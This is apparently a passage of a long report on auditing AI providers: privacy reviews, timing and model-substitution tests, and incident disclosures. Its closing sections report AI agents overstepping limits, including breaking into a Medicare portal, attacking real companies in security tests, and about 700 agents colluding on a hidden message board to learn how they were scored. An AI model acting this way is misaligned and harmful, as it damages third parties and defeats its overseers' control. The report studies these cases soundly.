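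A more basic limitation of the log was that, at the time of the review, only Google and auditors with internal access granted by Google could verify whether the system's components were compromised. The instructions for auditors also didn't explain how to confirm that a signing key was the right one, so a signature from an attacker's key could have been accepted.

### Eleven findings, none marked as fixed

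| What the finding meant | Risk | Google's response |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers could overload programs that use the session software (two findings) | Medium | Working on both |
| Timing could sometimes link a person to a request | Medium | Other users' traffic hides individuals |
| The session protocol didn't verify a full record of its own messages | Low | Designing a fix |
| The check on Android phones' certificates was fragile and possibly insecure | Low | None specific |
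| A malicious app could use up a phone's allowance and lock its owner out | Low | Investigating |
| Some code didn't match its documentation | Low | None specific |
| Google and a relay company could identify users together | Informational | None specific |
| The service relied on phone certificates that others could steal or misuse (two findings) | Informational | None specific |
| Developers could see programs' error messages after a crash | Informational | Automatic redaction removes user data |

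The timing weakness means that an insider who can see when people connect and when requests arrive may be able to match the two. A guess based on timing alone has a 0.1% chance of being right if 1,000 people connect in the same few moments, but is certain to be right if only one person does. Anderson and colleagues rated the weakness hard to exploit but called timing the most prominent privacy risk in the system, because a lone insider could in theory use it and would probably go unnoticed. Google called the risk theoretical and relied on many people connecting at once to hide each user. That is a reasonable answer for a busy service but a weaker one for a new service available on a few phone models. The reviewers understood that Google was developing a further safeguard.

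The finding about relay companies concerns a limit of the design. If Google and a relay company such as Cloudflare pooled their records, they could work out who had asked what. Doing so would breach a contract and damage both companies' reputations, so the reviewers thought a court order was the most likely cause. The privacy promise is therefore weaker where a judge can order both companies to cooperate.

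All eleven findings have the status "Reported" in the final version of the report, dated November 8, 2025, three days before the launch. Google may have fixed some of them by then. It told NCC Group that it had corrected a separate problem in its log-checking tool. NCC Group's review for Meta showed which findings Meta had fixed, but Google's customers had no such list, and Google doesn't appear to have published one since.

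### Did an external auditor "validate" the design?

Google wrote in its brief that an external auditor had "validated that our system design meets strict privacy and security guidelines". The 21 days spent on architecture and the favorable conclusion about insiders give this some support. But the public report doesn't name any guidelines the reviewers used to assess the design, and it warns that using NCC Group's services doesn't guarantee a system's security. Google could accurately have written that an external reviewer examined most of its design and found no serious flaws.

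In the same passage, Google called the review a foundational step and promised "deeper independent verifiability over time". It said it would let experts inspect the attestation evidence from phones and servers. It also said it would continue outside audits, with more code and compiled programs open to inspection, and expand its bug bounty program to cover Private AI Compute.

Google delivered part of this in September 2026. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google revised its technical brief, released the results of an outside audit, and published a log of its server software that is meant to resist tampering. Phones and other devices are supposed to confirm that a server's software is genuine before they send it personal data. Pogorelec's wording leaves open whether phones already check servers against the public log. If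 they do, Google has closed the biggest gap in the original design. Researchers would also need the programs themselves, not only their fingerprints.

Google invited the privacy community to review the system's architecture and security proofs, but it doesn't appear to have announced rewards for finding flaws in Private AI Compute. Apple began offering rewards for flaws in its own system within months of launching it.

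Google employees have also proposed a standard way for services to declare which of their privacy claims outsiders can test. Laurie, Santoro and colleagues presented it in slides titled *A standard for transparency and falsifiability for privacy and security infrastructure*, describing the aim as moving from "trust us" to "verify us". They submitted a draft to the IETF, the body behind many internet standards, and were still revising it in June 2026 (Laurie, 2026). Such declarations would help customers compare Google with Apple or Meta, but a company could make one even if nobody had tested its service.

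Google announced new TPU systems in November 2026 in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* calls the 8tx Google's first confidential TPU and reports that it uses AMD host processors. If the 8tx is the first, that helps explain why Google had described the earlier TPU platform only as comparable to a trusted execution environment. Moving Private AI Compute to the new chips could strengthen the protection when the model reads the user's text.

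### A memory that outlasts the session

Until September 2026, Private AI Compute retained nothing after a task ended. Google's brief had concluded from this that "attackers cannot access past data". But without stored data, an assistant can't resume yesterday's conversation on another device. In Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026), Google's Private AI Compute team announced a persistent memory layer and compared it to a digital vault.

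Pogorelec describes a design in which each user gets a separate encrypted database on Google's servers, and only the user's devices hold the keys. When the model needs the stored information, the device opens an encrypted channel to a protected machine. The machine temporarily decrypts the data in isolated memory, processes the request, saves anything new and encrypts the data again. Google presented its examples, such as looking up assembly instructions on a laptop after viewing them through smart glasses, as possibilities, not products.

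While the vault is closed, this protects the data well. Someone who copied the database would get only encrypted data. A court could order Google to preserve the database, as one ordered OpenAI to preserve its logs, but Google would have nothing readable to hand over. If the user's devices destroyed the keys, every remaining copy would be permanently unreadable.

The risk is greater while the vault is open. Suppose the doctor makes 20 requests a day, and an attacker controls the protected machine for one day. Without memory, the attacker could read at most 20 requests. With a year of memory, the attacker could read up to

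20 × 365 = 7,300

requests' worth of stored context, if the machine unlocks the whole database at once. A design that unlocked only the few entries needed for each question would expose much less. The memory could also hold summaries instead of full conversations, though a short summary of a patient's illness may be as sensitive as the original.

Memory also makes it harder to keep users anonymous. In 2025 the reviewers counted it as a strength that nobody could link two requests to the same user, because each prompt started a fresh session. With memory, a user's requests must open the same personal database every time. Unless Google hides which database a request opens, its servers could recognize a returning user, even without knowing the person's name.

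A memory that follows users across devices needs a way to give a new laptop the encryption key. If the user approves the laptop from a phone that already has the key, Google still can't open the vault. If Google's account system could add a device without that approval, so could Google or a thief who had taken over the account. The claim that only the user can open the vault would then depend on account security as much as on encryption.

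NCC Group's findings don't cover the assistant's memory because Google announced it a year after the review ended. Pogorelec doesn't name the auditor whose results Google published in September or report whether that audit examined the memory. A doctor deciding whether to let the assistant remember patients should wait for a named reviewer to examine how a new device gets the key and how much of the database each request unlocks.

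## Tests of AI services from the outside

Google and Meta invited NCC Group and Trail of Bits to study their systems and showed them code. Most AI services have no published review, but anyone with an account can send requests and examine the answers. Researchers have used this access to test providers' promises that customers are kept separate on shared machines and that they get the model they pay for.

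### Timing and shared caches

A server starts answering sooner if the opening of the prompt is still in its cache. If customers share a cache, any of them can infer from a fast start that somebody else recently sent text with the same opening.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They compared response times for random prompts that could not have been in any cache with response times for prompts that would have been there if the provider kept one. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that a test tries to disprove, was that the provider didn't cache prompts, so the two sets of times would differ only by chance. They collected 250 response times for each set and measured the largest difference between the sets in the share of answers that had started by any given moment. They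 reported a cache only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

Researchers found caching at eight providers. Seven of them shared a cache between unrelated customers: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for use in search. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's shared their caches only within an organization, as both companies' documentation stated.

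The leak could in principle have let a stranger learn that someone had recently sent a particular text, but not who had sent it. Gu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct unknown prompts piece by piece and couldn't, because one wrong guess spoils everything after it. They thought it might be easier to recover details typed into a known template, such as a hospital's standard referral letter. The timing also indicated the basic architecture of OpenAI's embedding model, which the company had never published.

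Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper came out. The tests cost only $1.69 to $8.44 each on the chat models.

Failing to find a shared cache with a timing test is weaker evidence than finding one. DeepSeek reports in each answer how much of the prompt came from its cache, yet Gu and colleagues could not detect the cache from response times. A provider could also delay cached answers so that they take as long as uncached ones. This would stop customers from using timing to spy on each other, but it would also hide a shared cache from the test.

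### Is it the same model?

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested whether the companies that host Meta's Llama models were serving the models Meta had released. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run their own copy for comparison. A host may have changed the model by retraining it, adding a hidden watermark to its text, or quantizing it, which means storing the weights as less precise numbers to save money.

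The null hypothesis was that the host's answers and the reference's answers come from the same distribution. The researchers collected around 250 answers from each side, mostly about ten for each of 25 prompts. They compared answers position by position and counted matches. If the host is running the same model, its answers should resemble the reference's about as much as the reference's answers resemble one another. In trials on models the researchers had altered themselves, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%.

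They then tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, where an endpoint is one model offered by one host, and 11 failed. Many hosts run models at 16-bit precision, which is commonly accepted, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision model and the 16-bit version.

| Host | Llama endpoints tested | Endpoints that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
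| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra, Together | 4 each | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Some of the differences were large. On one task, Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test can't show what caused the differences. Only Fireworks and Together had disclosed changes that might alter answers, and Together, which had disclosed quantization, passed every test. Either Together's endpoints in the study weren't quantized or the test failed to detect it.

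Percy Liang worked on both this study and the caching study. He also co-founded Together, one of the companies tested, and neither study found a problem with its service. Both papers disclose this connection, and the researchers published their code, so a rival who suspects favoritism can rerun the audits, none of which cost more than a dollar.

### Why a few answers aren't enough

Suppose the real model starts its answer to a question with "Yes" 60% of the time, and a cheaper substitute does so 50% of the time. The hospital asks the question repeatedly and concludes that the service is running the model whose rate is closer to the observed rate.

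| Answers collected | Gap between the models | Typical random swing | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | 16 points | 37% |
| 100 | 10 points | 5 points | 16% |
| 400 | 10 points | 2.5 points | 2% |

If the provider sends only one request in five to the substitute, the hospital will see "Yes" 58% of the time, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2. The number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so the hospital needs 25 times as many, or 10,000, to be equally sure. For a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's 2025 routing bug did at first, the hospital would need 6.25 million answers.

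Real tests use the whole text of each answer, not just its first word, which is why 250 answers were enough for Gao and colleagues. The penalty for mixing also applies to these tests.

### A host that wants to pass

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) played the role of a provider that swaps models and tries to avoid getting caught, and tested which detection methods would catch it. They did not count how many real services do this.

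Most outside tests were bad at detecting quantization. Software trained to recognize models by their writing style could tell a model from its quantized version only about half the time, no better than chance. Benchmarks helped little, since the larger Llama 3 model scored 78.2% on a standard multiple-choice test and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Asking a model what it is reveals its family at best, and a hidden instruction could usually make models from other companies identify themselves as Llama.

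The test from *Model Equality Testing* was better at detecting complete swaps of large models. But when only 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version, it did no better than chance. With smaller models, it seldom detected the 8-bit version even when every answer came from it, a much worse result than the 77.4% in the original paper.

A provider can also treat tests differently from ordinary traffic. If it recognizes a well-known benchmark question, it can send that question to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. The best defense is to test with prompts that look like the customer's normal work, and Gao and colleagues designed their method to allow this. A hospital, for example, could use old, anonymized questions from its own doctors.

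Cai and colleagues got the strongest signal from log probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each word. These depend closely on the weights, but providers can refuse to supply them, and Anthropic didn't offer them in March 2025. The researchers thought attestation was more robust, though it needs the provider's cooperation.

Research in 2026 has concentrated on partial substitution and on resellers. In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies note that honest providers also alter answers through undocumented settings, such as the amount of randomness or a default system prompt. These settings shift all the answers a little, whereas substituting another model on some requests produces a few answers that the claimed model would hardly ever give. The researchers look for those unlikely answers, and report that this catches low rates of substitution with few queries.

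The choice of question matters a great deal. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), researchers compared a very small open model with its 4-bit version. On one question, the 4-bit version's answers were recognizable 42% of the time. If it handled a tenth of the traffic, each request would have a 4.2% chance of exposing it, and 72 requests would give

1 − 0.958⁷² ≈ 95%

On another question the rate was 6%, barely above the 5% false alarm rate, so no reasonable number of requests would have given a clear result.

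Resellers are easier to test than the AI companies, because testers can use the official service as the reference even when the model's weights are secret. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), researchers applied Gao and colleagues' test to three unofficial resellers. At one, the models sold as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed measurably from OpenAI's. The researchers warn that passing the test doesn't certify a reseller as honest, because the test covers only the answers they sampled.

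### Moonshot's checks on companies that host Kimi

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, releases the weights of its Kimi models, and many other companies host them. After complaints that Kimi K2 worked worse on some hosts than on others, Moonshot published a test called *K2 Vendor Verifier*. The test sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. It measures how often the model calls a tool, such as a search engine or a calendar, on the same requests in both services, and whether the calls are correctly formatted.

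Repeated runs on Moonshot's own service don't agree perfectly. Their average agreement score was 76% for the K2 Thinking model, so Moonshot set the pass mark at 73%. For another version, K2-0905, the average was 84% and the pass mark 80%. In the results from November 15, 2025, two of the 11 outside hosts of K2 Thinking failed, Novita with 72.2% and Chutes with 68.1%. Novita was close enough to the pass mark that it might have passed on a second run. Two of the 12 hosts of K2-0905 also failed, Groq with 69.5% and Nebius with 50.6%. The model at Nebius called a tool 644 times, compared with 1,274 times for Moonshot's.

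Several hosts that passed the agreement test did poorly on format. At Together, Baseten, AtlasCloud and Volc, more than a quarter of K2-0905's tool calls were malformed. The free serving programs vLLM and SGLang, which any host can install, produced malformed calls at similar rates, so the hosts' software may simply not have handled the model well yet. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on vLLM's site, describes a first attempt to run K2 on vLLM that fell far short of Moonshot's results.

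Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so it competes with the hosts it grades. In its newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot presents the verifier and then says that independent tests favor its official service. However, it published the testing program and half of the test questions, so a host can check a grade it disputes. A host could also tune its service to the published questions.

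In April 2026 Moonshot AI replaced the test with a broader one. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that differences between hosts were "widespread", but that misused settings caused a significant portion of the odd scores people had reported. The new test has six checks, including image reading and long mathematical answers, and takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. Moonshot also promised to publish a leaderboard and give hosts early access to models so they could fix mistakes before customers found them.

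### What hosts say went wrong

In August 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at different hosts on a set of competition mathematics problems. Six hosts scored 93.3% and Azure scored 80%. Willison (2025) reports in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that Microsoft's Lucas Pickup explained the gap. Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the customer's choice of reasoning effort and gave everyone "medium". Microsoft fixed it, and within days Azure also scored 93.3%. The outside test revealed that customers who had asked for high effort had not been getting it, even though the model had not been swapped.

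CompactifAI, which advertises compressed versions of open models, had the lowest score, 36.7%. A test that only detects a difference would not distinguish this disclosed product choice from Azure's bug.

Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing regular comparisons of hosts in August, using its own copy of each model as the reference. For GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, the main cause of low scores was a cap on answer length, which cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. Hosts with the lowest caps scored half the reference score or less on a set of very hard questions. For gpt-oss-120b, the problems were mostly in how hosts handled tool calls and how much the model reasoned at the same nominal setting. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

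Some gaps remain. In a later comparison, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* scored 15 hosts of that model from 78% of the reference (Google Vertex) to 104% (Amazon Bedrock), with Together at 81%. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析* found that the 11 hosts of Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranged only from 95% to 101%. Moonshot's work with the hosts may have helped, but the models are too different for the comparison to prove it. Each score also applies only to the date it was measured, because a host can change its settings afterwards.

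Rounding and hardware cause smaller differences that better settings can't fix. Cai and colleagues turned randomness off and sent 100 questions to several services and to their own copies of the same two small models. The outputs never matched exactly, so a hospital that treated any mismatch as evidence of cheating would accuse every service it tried.

### Closed models and unread logs

Customers have no reference copy of GPT or Claude, so they can only look for changes in the answers over time, and those changes may just mean that the provider adjusted a filter or the serving software. Customers also pay for things they never see, such as the hidden reasoning before an answer. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (November 2026) proposes a way to test, without a reference copy, whether a service delivers the reasoning effort customers paid for. This is the right problem to work on because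 most of the money in this market goes to models with secret weights.

Tests from the outside cannot check a provider's promises about data retention and staff access. If the provider copied each prompt into a file that its engineers could open, the customer would still get the same answers. Timing the responses would hardly help, because the dishonest program in Husain and Nguyen's experiment was barely slower than the honest one.

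## How providers have disclosed incidents

Customers usually learn about a forgotten log or an intruder in a database only when someone, most often the provider, reports it. These reports are also evidence about the provider's everyday promises on data handling, because a description of what leaked shows what the company was storing and who could access it.

Suppose the hospital hears that its AI provider has had a breach. It needs the dates, to work out whether its doctors were using the service at the time, and the scope, meaning which products, customers and kinds of data the breach involved. It also needs the cause, to help judge whether the same thing could happen again. If the provider says that nobody took patient data, the hospital should ask what records support that. It also needs to know what the provider has fixed and whether anyone outside the company has checked the provider's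 explanation. Providers have mostly explained causes and remedies well, but they have rarely let outsiders check anything.

### ChatGPT shows users other people's data, March 2023

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, 2023, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in canceled requests inside ChatGPT. Because of a bug in a free software library, a canceled request could leave its answer in a shared connection, where another user's request might pick it up. Some people saw the titles of strangers' chats. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says a bug leaked sensitive ChatGPT user data*, users posted screenshots on Reddit, and OpenAI took the service offline for nearly ten hours.

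More seriously, OpenAI said its investigation had found that the bug might have shown other users the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in a nine-hour window. These included names, email and payment addresses, card expiration dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but never full card numbers. OpenAI published its account that Friday, four days after the fault began. By then it had patched the bug and contacted the subscribers concerned.

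OpenAI's first public account was good for one written in four days. The company gave the start and end of the exposure to the hour, explained the cause in enough detail for other companies to check their own software, and told subscribers exactly which actions would have exposed someone else's details. It also admitted that the bug might have leaked data before March 20. But it didn't say how many subscribers made up the 1.2%, whether it had told any authority, or whether anyone outside had checked its work. Its fixes included better logging to confirm that the bug had stopped, so its earlier logs were probably not good enough to rule out older leaks.

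The fault was in ordinary website software, not in the model or the AI chips, and it broke the isolation between customers. Attestation would probably not have caught it, because the faulty library was part of the software that OpenAI meant to run.

### DeepSeek's open database, January 2025

In January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz examined the internet-facing systems of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Wiz says it took minutes to find a database that anyone could open and control without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, the oldest from January 6, including users' chats in readable text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database. Wiz then published its findings on January 29, as Fortune (2025) reported.

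Wiz did not say when it found the database or how long it had been open. It deliberately ran no intrusive queries, so it couldn't count the people whose chats were in the logs, and it couldn't tell whether someone else had already copied the logs. Only DeepSeek could answer those questions, from whatever access records it kept. Wiz sells protection against this sort of mistake and ended its article with an invitation to book a demonstration. That doesn't make the findings doubtful, but it explains why an outside finder's account concentrates on the discovery and gives customers little help in working out whether they were affected.

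The exposure is also a good argument for zero data retention, because outsiders who get into a database can't read chats that were never stored there.

### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's routing bug, which began on August 5, 2025, was one of three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse late that summer. A faulty setting introduced on some servers on August 25 caused Claude to make mistakes such as putting Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, until Anthropic reversed the change on September 2. A third fault, in the software that prepares Claude for Google's chips, sometimes excluded the most likely next word from the model's options.

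Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its own benchmark tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also slowed the search by limiting engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. If a provider made it technically impossible for staff to read requests, it would have even more trouble finding such bugs and would need better automatic tests.

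Anthropic told customers about the faults in stages. Willison (2025) notes that the company had already reported a fault that affected its Opus models for 56.5 hours. *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on Anthropic's status page, described the routing bug on September 9, 35 days after it began. On September 12 the company promised a technical account, which it published on September 17.

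The first notices were partly wrong. On September 9 Anthropic said it had rolled out a fix for the routing bug and resolved the incident. It later said that it had deployed the fix on September 4, had finished rolling it out to its own platforms and Google's only by September 16, and was still rolling it out on Amazon's. Anthropic also added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on September 12.

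Anthropic's final account explains the cause more thoroughly than any other disclosure in these cases, down to the compiler setting involved. It is weaker on scope. Anthropic gave the share of all requests that went to the wrong servers, but a hospital couldn't use that figure to find out which of its own answers were bad. Anthropic presumably had routing records it could have used to tell each customer how many of its requests were misrouted and when.

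### Breaches through OpenAI's suppliers, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to see how people used the website where developers manage their API accounts. On November 9, 2025, Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had broken into part of its systems and exported data. All Things How's *OpenAI severs Mixpanel over breach that exposed API user data* says Mixpanel blamed a text-message phishing campaign it had detected on November 8. Mixpanel gave OpenAI a copy of the stolen data on November 25, and OpenAI published a notice the next day.

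OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists what the attacker might have taken, including names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. The attacker got no prompts, answers, passwords or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers to expect convincing phishing emails. The warning, the most useful part of the notice, came 17 days after Mixpanel discovered the theft. OpenAI knew earlier that Mixpanel was investigating but didn't say when it had found out.

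On December 19 OpenAI corrected its notice, which had said that the incident affected API users. The incident also involved some ChatGPT users who had contacted the help center or logged in to the developer website. OpenAI says it had identified and notified those people along with everyone else, so the correction mattered mainly to people who had relied on the public notice and on news reports that repeated it. All Things How, for example, had told ChatGPT users that the breach didn't concern them.

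In 2026, attackers put malicious code into TanStack, a free library that many programmers use, and it infected two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI said in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), dated May 13, that the attackers had copied a limited amount of login material from its internal code repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. OpenAI replaced the certificates and gave Mac users until June 12 to update their apps.

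OpenAI admitted that, after an earlier attack of the same kind, it had begun installing controls that would have blocked the malicious code but hadn't yet reached the two affected devices. It gave much less detail about timing, saying only that it had "recently" identified the problem. It hired an outside forensics firm, which is better than investigating alone, but didn't name the firm or publish its findings.

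OpenAI found "no evidence" that the attackers had accessed user data. That phrase is stronger evidence from a company that has kept detailed access logs for a year and read them all than from a company with no logs, which could truthfully write the same words. A better notice would also state which logs the investigators read and what period those logs covered. In its catalog entry for the 2026 flaw in Private Cloud Compute, Apple didn't say whether it had looked for such evidence.

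### The Australian Medicare portal, June to September 2026

The remaining cases happened during research or testing rather than in a serving system. AI agents broke into other organizations' computers, so most of the people who needed to be told weren't customers. These cases show how AI companies behave when no one else knows about an incident.

Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get private data from one Australian health agency, it broke into the statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files.

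Most of what the public knows about the notification comes from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on November 23, after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs this timeline from them:

- By August 12 OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after searching back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". That was up to 54 days after the break-in.
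- On September 10, at least 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public.
- Agency staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, during a daily sweep of the inbox.
- On September 15 the agency confirmed that the weakness was real.
- The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

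The Australian government had made the breach public by September 24. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

OpenAI can defend the first delay more easily than the second. Finding one bad run among billions is hard, and a company that looks for old incidents deserves some credit. But once OpenAI had recorded the break-in, it knew about a weakness in a government server that the server's owner was unaware of. The email it eventually sent was fairly short and not especially detailed. It described what the model had read, said OpenAI had found no sign that the model accessed patient-level records or personal information, and offered a briefing. OpenAI could have sent a shorter version in August, followed up with a phone call, and supplied the evidence later.

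The documents also show delays on the Australian side, which neither party would have been eager to publicize, and officials' worry that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. These details came out only through a parliamentary request. The documents provide an independent check on the dates, but not on OpenAI's claim about patient records. The best evidence for that claim is the agent's own log.

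OpenAI has since made disclosure more regular. On September 16 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers cases where a model acts against its developers' wishes, along with reports on six incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing a new internal process for raising safety issues. The framework is voluntary and followed criticism over another incident, involving OpenAI's agents and a German wiki, which Reuters said the company's leaders had known about for weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed an EU code with reporting deadlines for two categories of incident, but that the wiki incident fitted neither.

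By mid-October the list had grown to 19 incidents. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had found or disclosed them months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. OpenAI didn't name the government and didn't immediately answer Fortune's question about it. Perhaps the government asked not to be named, or OpenAI wanted to protect a site that was still vulnerable. Without the name, the public can't ask the website's owner whether OpenAI's account is right.

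A company that publishes 19 incidents can look worse than one that publishes none. Customers who compare providers by the number of published incidents would reward them for not disclosing incidents.

### Anthropic's report of July 30, 2026

Anthropic publicly reported its incidents a week after it began looking for them. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests and stopped all such testing. It had identified three incidents by July 24, told the organizations it could reach on July 27, and published its report on July 30.

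The tests were exercises in which Claude had to find a secret by breaking into fictional companies' computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it had no internet access, but that a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. The setup belonged to Irregular, the security company that had worked with Anthropic on its design for confidential inference. Claude ended up attacking real companies:

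- In four runs, it broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got login details and several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considered this the most serious case.
- In another, it published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems downloaded in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose login details Claude then took and used.
- In the last, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realized that the company was real.

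Anthropic's report is strong on scope because it gives the size of the search as well as the result. The company said it had searched 141,006 test runs and found six that went wrong. It named two of the three models, described the third only as an internal research model, and gave a reason for each failure. The earliest incident dated from April, about three months before anyone at Anthropic noticed. The two organizations Anthropic had contacted hadn't noticed either, and it was still trying to reach the third.

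Anthropic's account of the cause changed in about a month. On July 30 it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the model's tendency to do what people want. It contrasted its conduct with OpenAI's and presented the discovery as the result of a proactive review, though OpenAI's announcement had prompted that review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems. Claude had tended to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet, and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic said it still didn't know whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their targets were real.

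The August post lists remedies in unusual detail. Anthropic now runs a filter that alerts a person and blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test before they take effect. The company asks outside testers to cut off internet access by default, confirm before each test that it is off, and tell the model clearly what it may not touch. Anthropic also admitted that it had usually reviewed only a sample of its test records after the fact.

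It is less clear who checked Anthropic's account. Anthropic worked with Irregular, which had built the faulty setup and so was hardly an independent judge. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review in which METR would get all the transcripts, and on August 31 it was still planning one. It promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the rest to protect the companies that Claude had attacked.

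Both OpenAI and Anthropic found old incidents because they had kept full records of their own test runs. Neither could search a zero-retention customer's traffic this way. Customers therefore have good reason to want providers to keep long records of internal testing and as little private customer data as possible.

### An outside account of the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face case shows that an independent investigator can add to the basic facts of an incident. On July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber-intelligence agency, wrote that OpenAI had been testing the maximum hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, and that the models had gone on to access Hugging Face. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* added, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI didn't notice until well after others had contained the threat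 and alerted the FBI.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. iTnews had described a single agent. METR also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI would score them, rather than to steal the answers to the test.

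These findings change what a reader would want fixed. Because hundreds of supposedly separate agents cooperated, the company has to ask why its isolation between them failed and why nobody noticed the message board, whereas a stronger barrier might be enough if only one agent had escaped. The motive also raises questions about how OpenAI rewards its models in training. A company could have found all of this itself but would have had less reason to publish it.

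METR presumably needed OpenAI's records to do the work, so its independence was limited. It investigated how the agents behaved, which is separate from how quickly OpenAI's staff responded. The claim that OpenAI took about a week to notice still depends on anonymous sources.

### How soon to tell, and how much

The main argument for waiting is accuracy, since investigators know little on the first day and a wrong notice can frighten customers who were never at risk. In these cases, early notices did little visible harm, and their errors mostly understated the incidents. The first accounts of the Claude faults and the Mixpanel breach omitted some of what was affected, and Anthropic's first explanation of its July incidents was milder than its second. A hospital should therefore treat a first notice as the least that happened and ask for an update a few weeks later. Providers could help by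 dating every correction and leaving it visible, as OpenAI did in the Mixpanel case.

The cost of waiting is larger when the victim has an open weakness. Suppose that the chance of another attacker finding the Medicare weakness was 1% a day. Over the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, the chance that somebody would find it was

1 − 0.99²⁹ ≈ 25%

With a three-day delay like Anthropic's, it would have been 3%. The 1% is invented, but the comparison holds for any small rate. So the fear of helping attackers, which companies often cite as a reason to say little, is a reason to warn the victim privately as soon as possible.

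That fear justifies withholding some details from the public. Outsiders don't need to know how to exploit an unrepaired weakness, and naming a company whose passwords have just leaked invites more attacks. But dates, kinds of data, numbers of customers and the name of an outside reviewer help an attacker very little. In the Mixpanel case, an earlier public notice would have hurt the attackers by warning people that the stolen names and addresses could be used for phishing.

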